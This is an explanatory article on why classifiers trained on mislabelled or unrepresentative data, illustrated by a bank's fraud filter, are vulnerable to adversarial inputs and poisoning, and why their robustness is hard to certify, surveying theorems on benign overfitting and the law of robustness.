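# Classifiers trained on biased or noisy data: why they fail under attack and why their safety is hard to certify

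## Classifiers, imperfect data and attackers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, known as labels. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that look for tumours in X-rays or check payments for fraud. In most classifiers, a learning algorithm fits the sorting rule to a training set of past inputs, each with a label, so faults in the training set can end up in the rule. Commonly, some labels are wrong, and some kinds of input appear too often or not at all. A classifier trained on such data may do well on ordinary tests but fail when somebody chooses inputs to defeat it. The same faults make its safety hard to prove, because the proofs depend on assumptions about the data.

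Suppose a bank trains a filter to stop fraudulent messages before they reach its customers. The training set holds 100,000 old messages, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Staff caught 7,000 of these, and the other 3,000 are labelled "legitimate". Of the 7,000 caught, 6,000 are fake parcel notices that customers forwarded to a single mailbox. We write $x$ for a message, $f(x)$ for the filter's verdict on it and $f^\ast(x)$ for its true label.

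The bank tests the filter on another 10,000 messages held back from training and counts how often its verdict differs from the recorded label. If that happens 100 times, the test error is 1%, with a margin of sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. This figure predicts how the filter will do in use only if old and new messages come from the same distribution, meaning that the probability of each combination of message and label stays the same. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, describe this as the assumption behind traditional supervised learning and add that real data often violate it.

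The test messages must also be new to the filter and correctly labelled, and neither can be assumed. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers routinely use to compare document classifiers. They found that about 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) warns that a bank that splits its archive at random has the same problem, because fraud campaigns reuse their templates. Larson and Leach also found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, yet the best published classifier disagrees with the recorded labels on only 1.2% of test documents. If the test portion is no cleaner than the rest, that classifier must be reproducing the wrong label on roughly 9% of them. This collection is worse than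 most, but *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten well-known test sets.

### Wrong labels

Label noise means training examples whose recorded label differs from the true one, and the noise rate η is the share of such examples. In the bank's data, 3,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, so η is 3%. How the errors affect a classifier depends on how they arose, and theorists use several models of how label errors arise.

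The simplest is random classification noise, in which each label flips with probability η, independently of the other labels and of the message's content. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) start from this model in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, where the recorded label equals $f^\ast(x)$ with probability 1 − η. The model is convenient for proofs but describes the bank poorly, because the bank's errors are all frauds labelled as legitimate. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in audit records, where confirmed frauds are reliable but a "no" may only mean that nobody looked. The bank's overall error rate of 3% hides the fact that 30% of its frauds are mislabelled. Recent frauds are the least likely to have been discovered, so their labels are even less reliable. In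 the company records used in *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), investigators detected only 30% of cases within the same year.

Under Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary with the input. Each message x has its own rate η(x), and the only condition is that every rate stays below some ceiling that is itself below 1/2. Staff might mislabel a crude lottery scam one time in a hundred and a careful imitation of the bank's own letters four times in ten. The ceiling keeps the true label likelier than the wrong one for every message, so with enough similar examples the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, whereas at exactly 1/2 the labels would be random. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this condition helps when the task is to separate two classes with a flat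 boundary and the inputs follow a bell curve in many dimensions. Under Massart noise with a ceiling clearly below 1/2, a known algorithm gets within any chosen margin of the best achievable error in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Without the condition, theorists believe that the running time must grow exponentially as the margin shrinks.

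"Without the condition" here means worst-case noise, where somebody chooses which labels to flip and the only limit is how many. When an attacker does this, it is usually called poisoning. A fraudster could open a few accounts at the bank, send himself fraudulent messages and report each one as legitimate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces poisoning attacks on spam filters back to 2008. It also distinguishes attackers who control the labels from those who can only add examples that someone else will label correctly. Worst-case noise is the most pessimistic of these models, and it is useful because a result proved for every possible choice of 3,000 flips also holds for 3,000 honest mistakes.

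In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the mistakes people actually make by paying online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. This is a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and the true labels were already known. Three workers labelled each image. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced that to 9%. If the workers had erred independently at the single-worker rate, at most 8.3% of the voted labels would have been wrong, even if mistaken workers always chose the same wrong label. So the mistakes must cluster on particular images. Workers also tended to confuse classes that look alike, swapping trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs.

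Human error is therefore closer to Massart noise than to random flips, but it sometimes exceeds the ceiling. In a companion set with 100 classes, the most common label for pictures of pine trees was wrong, and more labels from the same people would only have confirmed the error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a measurement whose error comes from a mix of the item, the annotator and the setting. That also seems the right way to think about a bank's fraud desk, where a tired clerk and a good forgery are separate sources of error.

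### Unrepresentative samples and shifted data

Suppose the bank now pays for a perfect relabelling, so that η falls to zero. At least 6,000 of its 10,000 frauds are still parcel notices from one mailbox. This is biased sampling, because the mix of examples differs from what customers receive even though every label is right. The filter may treat the word "parcel" as the mark of fraud. The word would then be a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026) met this problem in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* after pooling six public email collections. Vocabulary from technical discussions appeared almost only in the legitimate mail, and they dropped it from their main model because it seemed to reflect the datasets rather than anybody's intent. Relabelling the data and widening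 the sample address different faults, so neither can replace the other.

In practice, label noise and biased sampling often have the same cause. Insurers learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that they traditionally chose which claims to investigate by expert rules, and later often by a fraud model's scores, always investigating the highest-scoring claims and never the lowest. The next model then trains on records in which frauds that the earlier model scored low are labeled honest (label noise) and the confirmed frauds all resemble claims it scored high (biased sampling).

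Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The probability of a message $x$ with label $y$ is $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. If the bank opened a branch in Portugal, messages would arrive in Portuguese, but the same things would count as fraud. Conditional shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose the bank used to text customers a link for confirming their address and stopped in March. From April the identical text is always fraud, but the old copies in the archive are labelled legitimate, so a filter trained on them learns the wrong label.

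How much accuracy a classifier loses when the data shifts depends on the model as well as on the data. When Larson and Leach gave their classifiers documents from other sources, those that used only the page image lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while those that used the text lost 3 or 4.

The two kinds of shift are harder to separate than the formula suggests. If no training message contained a QR code, the training data does not define $P(y \mid x)$ for QR-code messages, so asking whether it has changed makes no sense. Chen and Xia show that earlier definitions of conditional shift fail in this case. They instead match new inputs to old ones, mostly close neighbours, and compare the labels in each pair. This works, but the result depends on which inputs count as close, and that is far from obvious for messages.

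### What an attacker may change

The shifts described so far happen on their own, but an attacker causes one deliberately. What he can achieve depends on what he can change. He may be able to alter some training labels, as in poisoning. He may instead have to edit a given input within some limit, or he may be able to send any input he likes.

The second case has attracted most of the mathematics. Fix a way of measuring the distance between two inputs, such as the number of characters in which two messages differ, and a budget ρ. The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that an input drawn from the data has a misclassified point within that budget:

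$$R_\rho(f) = P\big[\text{some } z \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z) \neq f^\ast(x)\big]$$

With ρ = 0, the adversarial risk is the ordinary error rate, and it can only rise as ρ grows. The formula compares the verdict on the edited message $z$ with the true label of the original $x$, which is valid only if an edit of size ρ never turns a fraud into a legitimate message. If ρ is too large, the formula counts correct verdicts as errors. Adversarial risk is also an average over the data, so it can be low even when a few messages are very easy to attack.

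Finding such a $z$ is a search problem. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the usual benchmark. PGD finds the small change to the input that would most increase the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), takes a short step in that direction, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step exceeded the budget, and repeats. A misclassified $z$ proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, but PGD can miss one that exists. The method suits images because pixel values vary smoothly. Text can't be changed that way, so attacks on a message filter have to swap whole words or characters.

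Real fraudsters may not keep to a budget. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system in which an attacker must make his change undetectable and could not find a convincing one. A spammer, for example, writes a new message instead of slightly altering somebody else's, and it only has to carry his advertisement. They also tested attacks without a budget on the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest budgeted attacks its makers tested. Changing only the unimportant background pixels, with no limit on size, brought accuracy down to zero. An attacker who knew nothing about how the classifier worked could fool it by drawing a random line across the image, after a median of six attempts. Budgeted attacks are still worth studying, partly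 because a small ρ lets researchers give the neighbours of $x$ the same known label and so check the answers automatically. But a low $R_\rho$ is little evidence of robustness to anything other than small edits.

An attacker who chooses his inputs may not need to edit them to get past a filter. Suppose the filter is wrong on 1% of traffic, or 1,000 out of 100,000 messages a day, and misses frauds at the same rate. A fraudster who tries one typical scam after another has an even chance of getting one through within 69 attempts, and a 95% chance within 300. If he then sends 5,000 copies of the message that passed, the filter gets them all wrong. Its overall error rises from 1% to 5.7%, although the filter hasn't changed and is still wrong on only 1% of everyone else's messages. Frauds are a tenth of the bank's messages, so if all of the original errors are missed frauds, the filter misses one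 fraud in ten, and the fraudster has a better than even chance of getting one through within seven attempts.

Gilmer and colleagues call the first step of this the test set attack, and note that every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because each made some errors on its test set. The arithmetic assumes that the attacker can see what gets through and that the bank is slow to react. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, also cautions that it is usually too pessimistic to design as if an attacker were always present, though too optimistic to assume there will never be one.

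### Three things called a guarantee

When a vendor "guarantees" that a filter is safe, the word can stand for three different things.

It may refer to a test result, such as the filter misclassifying 100 of 10,000 held-back messages or the PGD attack succeeding on 12% of them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for such terms, defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. The result describes only those messages and that procedure. Extending it to next month's messages requires assuming that they come from the same distribution, and that assumption is not enough to extend it to a cleverer attack.

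A certificate, in the mathematical sense, is a proved statement about a model's behaviour that holds whenever its assumptions hold. For example, a certificate might state that changing up to two characters in a particular message cannot alter the filter's verdict. This rules out every attack on that message within the two-character limit, but it does not cover larger changes or establish that the original verdict was right. Certificates for learned models are also narrower than the word may suggest to someone who knows cryptography. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs of the kind cryptographers often rely on.

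The third is an attestation. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines this as a statement, issued after a review, that something has met specified requirements. Businesses often call the resulting document a certificate, which can be confused with the proof. The assessor may be independent of the vendor, but a vendor can also attest to its own product. A note to the definition adds that the statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. An attestation's value depends on the requirements. If they specify a test error below 2% but don't cover attacks, the bank's filter could pass an honest review even while letting through the fraudster's 5,000 copies.

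## How memorised label errors make a classifier easy to attack

The bank's archive contains 3,000 frauds that staff labelled "legitimate". A simple filter that adds up scores for a few hundred words can't reproduce all of those labels, because many of the 3,000 messages use much the same words as frauds that staff caught. A large neural network trained for long enough returns the recorded label on all 100,000 training messages, including the wrong ones. Theorists call this interpolation.

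Large networks that interpolate noisy data, fitting even the wrong labels, often still have low ordinary test error. Classical statistics treats interpolation of noisy data as a warning sign, since a rule that reproduces the errors in its training set ought to do badly on new data. Paleka and Sanyal credit Peter Bartlett and colleagues with naming this phenomenon "benign overfitting" in 2020.

For example, suppose a filter gives the true label everywhere except at the 3,000 mislabelled messages, where it gives the recorded one. It interpolates, yet it makes no mistakes on new messages unless one exactly repeats one of the 3,000. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, describe several real methods that come close to this. These methods follow a good smooth estimate except in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points, and their ordinary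 error falls as fast as any method's can. Neural networks usually lose some accuracy to the noise. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), interpolating models typically show "tempered" overfitting, where the noise leaves a lasting increase in test error but doesn't ruin the model.

These exceptions become harmful once an attacker looks for them. Suppose the filter catches a scam that differs by two characters from one of the 3,000. If the fraudster changes those two characters, the filter lets the message through. Each memorised error therefore exposes every correctly classified fraud within distance ρ of it, and the ball of radius ρ around a single point can contain many messages.

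In a one-dimensional example, the inputs are numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, all with the same true label, and 50 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. With ρ = 0.01, each wrong label exposes an interval of length 0.02. Allowing for overlaps, the 50 intervals cover about 64% of the line. A classifier that is wrong only at those 50 points therefore has a test error of zero and an adversarial risk of about 64%.

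Because all of the bank's wrong labels are on frauds, each one that the filter memorises is a way to get fraud through.

### From one wrong label to a theorem

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this picture into a theorem. It assumes random classification noise at rate η and a collection of $K$ balls of radius ρ/2 in the space of inputs. Together the balls must hold at least a share $c_1$ of the data, and each one must hold at least $c_2/K$. All the data inside a ball must have the same true label. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

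$$m \ge \frac{K}{\eta\, c_2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has adversarial risk of at least $c_1$. With that many examples, every ball is likely to contain a wrong label, and any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart. The kind of classifier and the way it was trained make no difference.

Both assumptions about the balls are strong. The data must be concentrated in a limited number of balls, none of them nearly empty, and the true label must not change within any ball. Well-separated round clusters, one for each class, would meet both assumptions, but Paleka and Sanyal doubted that real images do. They measured distances between images in CIFAR-10 and found that images from different classes were about as close together as images from the same class, so balls that meet both assumptions may not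 exist.

Their own theorem needs neither assumption. Choose any bounded region $C$ of the input space (strictly, a compact one), and write $\mu(C)$ for the probability that an input falls in it. The covering number $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover $C$. If

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has

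$$R_\rho(f) \ge \frac{\mu(C)}{4}.$$

One true class holds at least half of the probability in $C$. The proof covers that class's part of $C$ with $N$ balls and discards every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of that part's probability. The discarded balls together hold less than half of it, so the remaining balls hold more than half. That is at least a quarter of the probability in $C$, as the result states.

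It remains to show that every remaining ball catches a wrong label. A training example from the chosen class falls in a given ball and has its label flipped with probability at least η/(2N). With high probability, at least $\mu(C)m/4$ training examples come from that class, so the chance that they all miss the ball is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\eta}{2N}\right)^{\mu(C)m/4} \le e^{-\mu(C)\,m\,\eta/(8N)}.$$

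At the required $m$ this is at most δ/(2N), so the sum over at most $N$ balls is at most δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the chance that too few examples came from the class. Every input of the chosen class in a remaining ball is then within ρ of a point the classifier misclassifies. The argument still holds if inputs from the other class share the ball, so the balls no longer have to be pure.

With $N$ = 100, η = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and $\mu(C)$ = 1, the requirement is 16,000 × ln 4,000, or about 133,000 examples. An attacker can then defeat any interpolating classifier on at least a quarter of inputs, with 95% confidence. The interval from 0 to 1 also has a covering number of 100 when ρ = 0.01, but there 1,000 examples were enough to expose 64% of inputs. The theorem's bound is much more conservative because it has to hold for every distribution.

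Since the proof uses one class at a time, the bank can apply it to frauds alone. Suppose that each of its 10,000 frauds independently had a 30% chance of being labelled legitimate, and that every fraud lies within ρ/2 of one of 180 standard scams. The chance that a given well-filled ball contains no mislabelled fraud is then at most $e^{-3000/360}$, so the chance that this happens in any of the 180 balls is at most 4.3%. With more than 95% probability, then, more than half of all frauds are within ρ of a message that an interpolating filter passes. But the bank's errors aren't independent. Staff caught thousands of parcel notices, so the mistakes must be concentrated among other kinds of fraud.

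The region $C$ can also be small. If a tenth of all inputs are near-copies of one another, a single ball covers them, and about 5,900 examples are enough at the same η and δ. The guarantee is also weaker, covering only 2.5% of all inputs. Paleka and Sanyal note that shrinking $C$ in this way can give some lower bound at any sample size.

### Why the guarantee is empty for images

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. Researchers usually limit an attack on images by the largest change to any one pixel, and under that measure a ball of radius ρ/2 is a cube with side ρ. For ρ = 0.2, five cubes fit along each dimension, so covering the space of all possible pictures takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher estimate of 10⁷⁸⁴ samples. No dataset could be as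 large as either figure, but the effect they were trying to explain had appeared with 50,000 training images.

Real digits fill only a tiny part of that space, so perhaps the right covering number is far smaller. Paleka and Sanyal checked this idea against earlier results on CIFAR-10. If the pictures varied in only $k$ independent ways, multiplying ρ by four would divide the covering number by $4^k$, and the noise rate needed for a given adversarial risk would fall by about the same factor. In the experiments, adversarial error reached 80% both with η = 0.7 and a budget of 0.001 and with η = 0.1 and a budget of 0.004. This sevenfold fall in η implies that $k$ is about 1.4. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary in many more ways than that, so the theorem can't explain these results.

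A sharper proof would not help, because Paleka and Sanyal also found a case in which wrong labels do almost no harm. In their example, the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the true label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and ρ is below 1/4. There are $1.01^d$ training examples, with any noise rate below 1. The classifier is the one from the start of this section, which is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. Its adversarial risk goes to zero as $d$ grows.

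This happens because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about 1.4 apart, so a new input almost never comes within 1/4 of any training example, let alone a mislabelled one. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion examples. The setting is artificial, since almost no inputs have a first coordinate above 1/2 and one class is therefore nearly empty. But this one counterexample shows that any theorem covering all distributions and all interpolating classifiers must require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

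Peng and Yang found the same dependence on dimension in regression, where the model predicts a number. They studied every method that fits its $n$ noisy training values to within a fixed multiple of the noise level. Once the attack radius exceeds roughly $n^{-1/d}$, the typical spacing between examples, the worst-case error of these methods under attack stops shrinking as data accumulate. At a somewhat larger radius, the error grows with more data, because extra examples put more memorised noise within the attacker's reach. They call this the curse of sample size. In one of their simulations, going from 80 to 300 examples raised an interpolating method's error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25 but lowered that of a method that smooths over the noise from 0.19 to 0.12.

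Peng and Yang also trained a neural network on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, as the network fitted the training cars more closely, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The attacker could shift each predictor by a tenth of its range, which is above the threshold of $300^{-1/2}$, or about 0.06. With all seven predictors the threshold is about 0.44, and the damage was indeed milder. Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating deep networks can't be optimally robust, but for 60,000 pictures in 784 dimensions the threshold is 0.99 of the full range of a pixel. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the small attacks that fool image classifiers, and neither does Paleka and Sanyal's.

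### What happens when labels are flipped on purpose

The experiments are less ambiguous than the theory. Sanyal and colleagues first built a problem they could control completely, called toy-MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random Gaussian noise to either a single picture of a 0 or a single picture of a 1. They flipped a share η of the labels, trained a small network until it made no training errors, where possible, and attacked it with PGD (the search described earlier for a small, damaging change). The attack could change every pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

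With very little pixel noise, all the examples of a digit were practically identical. The network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones, so it did not memorise them, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise, each example had enough individual detail for the network to memorise its label. At the highest pixel-noise setting, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of η while adversarial error rose sharply. In that range, the bank would not have detected the problem with an ordinary test.

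Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the network's internal representation of each picture in two dimensions. Most of the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples, as the theory predicts. The timing of the vulnerability also fits the theory. After 20 training steps, the network separated the correctly labelled digits well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it was much harder to attack. By step 160, it had fitted all the wrong labels and there were many more adversarial examples.

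In an experiment on the full MNIST set, with ten digits and a larger network, a share η of the training pictures got random labels. One in ten of those labels would be correct by chance, so the true noise rate was slightly lower than η. Adversarial error again rose sharply with η, while test error rose much more slowly.

Wrong labels only partly explain adversarial examples. Networks trained on clean data are also vulnerable, and Sanyal and colleagues state that removing the noisy labels does not by itself make a network robust. They suspect that standard training also contributes by drawing overly simple boundaries between classes.

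### Human mistakes do less damage than random ones

The label errors in those experiments were random. To test the effect of human errors, Paleka and Sanyal used the majority-vote labels that Wei and colleagues had collected for CIFAR-10 (about 9% wrong) and CIFAR-100 (about 40% wrong). They trained a standard image network on each set until it fit every training label. For comparison, they trained the same network on the original labels and on labels flipped at random at the same rate as the human errors.

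On both datasets, randomly flipped labels reduced robustness to PGD attacks more than human labelling errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

Paleka and Sanyal explain this by arguing that people make mistakes in the long tail, the many rare kinds of example that each make up a tiny share of the data. A memorised error exposes only the inputs near it, and a rare example has few inputs near it. To test their explanation, they used a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a model does on an example when that example is left out of its training. A high score means that little else in the data resembles the example. Pictures that workers had mislabelled scored higher on average than the others.

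They also proved that adversarial risk can be much lower when label noise is confined to rare groups. Half of the data in their model comes from a few common groups and half from a far larger number of rare ones. If labels are flipped at random at rate η across all groups, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/8 once the sample is large enough. If only labels in the rare groups are flipped, at rate 2η, the overall noise rate is the same, but at the same sample size some interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk that shrinks towards zero as the number of rare groups grows. The result only shows that such a classifier exists, and training might produce a different one.

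Another explanation fits the experiment. Pictures that people mislabel, such as trucks mistaken for automobiles, may already lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip the classifier's prediction even without a wrong label nearby. A memorised error there would add little to the adversarial risk. The comparison does not distinguish this explanation from the tail explanation, and both may be partly right.

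If a fraudster finds that the bank's filter passes an unusual inheritance scam because a clerk once mislabelled a similar one, he can send thousands of them, and the scam's earlier rarity no longer protects the bank.

Some of the odd examples the filter memorises are correctly labelled and useful, so preventing all memorisation is an imperfect remedy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that memorising harmless rare examples improves accuracy on clean data but does little for robustness, whereas memorising harmful ones can also reduce accuracy on typical inputs. The two kinds are hard to distinguish during training because both disagree with their neighbours. Adversarial training tends to fit neither.

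### Random flips against chosen flips

If human errors are milder than random ones, one would expect a deliberate attacker to do far worse than either. Paleka and Sanyal proved that in one sense he can't. Their poisoner adds $\eta m$ examples with wrong labels to a training set of size $m$, placing them wherever they expose the most data. Random noise simply flips each label with probability η. If the random version gets a training set larger by a factor of about $\log m$, and the later attack on the finished classifier gets twice the radius, then with high probability

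$$R^{\text{random}}_{2\rho} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, R^{\text{poisoned}}_{\rho}.$$

The proof resembles that of the main theorem. Each poisoned example exposes a ball of radius ρ. Random noise can expose the same ball by putting a wrong label anywhere inside it. The radius doubles because an input on the far side of the ball may be 2ρ away from that label. The logarithm appears because the noise must hit every ball that matters, and reaching the last few takes many extra random draws when most draws land in balls already hit.

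The logarithm comes with a constant that makes the required archive very large in the bank's case. Suppose that 3,000 well-placed wrong labels in an archive of 100,000 messages would expose half of all messages. To match this within the factor of two, with 95% confidence, the formula behind the theorem requires about 4.4 million messages randomly mislabelled at the same 3% rate, which means 132,000 wrong labels. So random noise is nearly as harmful as poisoning at the same noise rate if the archive can grow. The guarantee still requires 44 times as many wrong labels from random noise as from poisoning, although fewer may be enough in practice because the formula covers the worst case. Certificates against a limited number of flipped labels avoid this comparison because they hold regardless of how the labels were flipped.

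### Why trained networks are more fragile than they need to be

In the sphere example, a high-dimensional classifier can memorise wrong labels almost harmlessly, yet networks trained on images with some wrong labels become much easier to attack. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this difference to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The harmless classifier is a smooth rule with thousands of tiny exceptions, and training doesn't produce anything like it.

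They illustrate the difference with inputs that lie along a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier makes exceptions only at the mislabelled points, so its adversarial risk is small and proportional to ρ. Another surrounds each mislabelled point with a T-shaped region. The stem touches the line only at the wrong label, so the ordinary error is still negligible, but the wide bar lies just above the line, and an attacker can push any input beneath it upwards into the bar. With a number of training examples proportional to 1/η, enough to include a few wrong labels, a fixed share of all inputs is open to this attack.

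They found something similar in a small network. They drew 50 points in three dimensions that hardly varied in the third, flipped 10% of the labels, and trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Within the plane where the data lay, the mislabelled points made only small patches around themselves vulnerable. A step of 0.04 out of the plane changed the predicted label of nearly every point. The equivalent for the bank's filter would be a string of characters that no customer ever types, and the training data would not have taught the network how to classify it. Three runs on 50 points illustrate the problem but can't establish that large networks fail in this way.

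The evidence is stronger for linear models. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more weights than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data exactly and the standard choice is the one with the smallest norm. In the benign case, inputs vary strongly in a few directions and faintly in many others. The model fits the label noise by placing weight on the faint directions. A new input has only a small component in each of these directions, so the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows.

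An attacker isn't restricted to natural changes and, with a budget α, can push the input straight along the weight vector $\hat\theta$ to shift the prediction by $\alpha\lVert\hat\theta\rVert$. Hao and Zhang proved that the length of this vector grows without limit as the model fits more noise, even if the true relationship is perfectly robust. For any fixed budget, the adversarial risk therefore goes to infinity while the ordinary risk goes to zero. When the labels contain no noise, the fitted vector is never longer than the true one. The noise therefore causes the fragility, which here affects every input, including those far from any mislabelled example.

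Label noise may also change which features a network relies on. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), networks trained on photographs with a larger share of random labels came to rely equally on broad shapes and fine detail, instead of mainly on broad shapes. A small attack can alter fine detail more easily.

Paleka and Sanyal conjectured that this sort of bias can remove the need for the impossibly large samples in their theorem. For a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and $d$ inputs, they expect the adversarial risk to exceed a constant once the number of samples reaches some polynomial in $k$ and $d$ divided by η. They modelled this on a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about how steep a small network must be if it fits random labels. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that earlier conjecture.

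For common kinds of network, the conjecture as literally stated is trivially true if its polynomial is large enough, because almost certainly no network interpolates the data. A network with $k$ neurons has about $kd$ weights, and a standard counting argument shows that it almost certainly can't fit the labels once the number of random flips is well above $kd$, up to a logarithmic factor. The substantive question is about networks big enough to memorise their training data, and nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation for them.

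Hao and Zhang's work is partial evidence for this. They extended their result to two-layer networks so wide that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values, so the networks behave much like linear models. The result also requires more input dimensions than training examples, and it is about squared error, so it doesn't directly bound how often a classifier gives the wrong label.

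However, Wang, Zhang and Arora proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) that a two-layer network can memorise noisy labels and remain robust. Their data form two clusters, one for each class, with some labels wrong. Adversarial training fits every recorded label, even under attack. Under moderate attacks, the error on new data stays close to the noise rate, which is about the best possible when the test labels are noisy too. The proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, which would allow about 55 training examples, compared with the 50,000 in the actual training set.

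## Model size, regularisation and adversarial training as remedies

The surest way to stop a filter memorising wrong labels is to correct them, but someone would have to reread 100,000 messages, and a second clerk may miss the same frauds as the first. The bank could instead keep the existing labels and use a much larger network, penalise solutions whose output changes too much when a message is slightly edited, or train on messages that an attack has altered.

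### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Suppose the filter turns each message into a list of $d$ numbers and gives it a score $s(x)$ between −1 (legitimate) and 1 (fraud), with the verdict depending on the sign. The Lipschitz constant of the score is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$|s(x)-s(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. It is the steepest rate at which the score changes anywhere. If $L$ = 2 and a fraud scores 0.6, an attacker has to move it by at least 0.3 to get it through. A filter that memorises a wrong label close to a correctly labelled message has to swing from one end of the scale to the other over that short distance, which pushes $L$ up.

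Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved how large $L$ must be when a model with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ noisy examples. Write σ² for the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. For labels of ±1 that flip at random with probability η, σ² is 4η(1 − η), or about 0.116 at the bank's η of 3%. If the average squared error on the training set falls to σ² − ε, the model must have fitted some of the noise, and with high probability

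$$L \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels, but $L$ is then at least of order √d. Keeping $L$ from growing with the dimension takes about $nd$ parameters. The bank's 100,000 messages have 300 numbers each. If we ignore everything in the formula except the square root, a network with 100,000 parameters would have an $L$ of at least 17, and reducing $L$ to 1 would take 30 million parameters.

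The theorem assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a modest $L$ is nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that such a function differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for some constant $c$. Uniform distributions on a sphere and high-dimensional Gaussians satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

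The proof starts with one function, chosen before looking at the labels, and bounds the chance that it fits them. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that about half are 1 and half are −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a class of $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times that. Rounding a network's parameters slightly leaves a finite number $N$ of different networks with $p$ parameters, and log $N$ is roughly $p$. A fit is then very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

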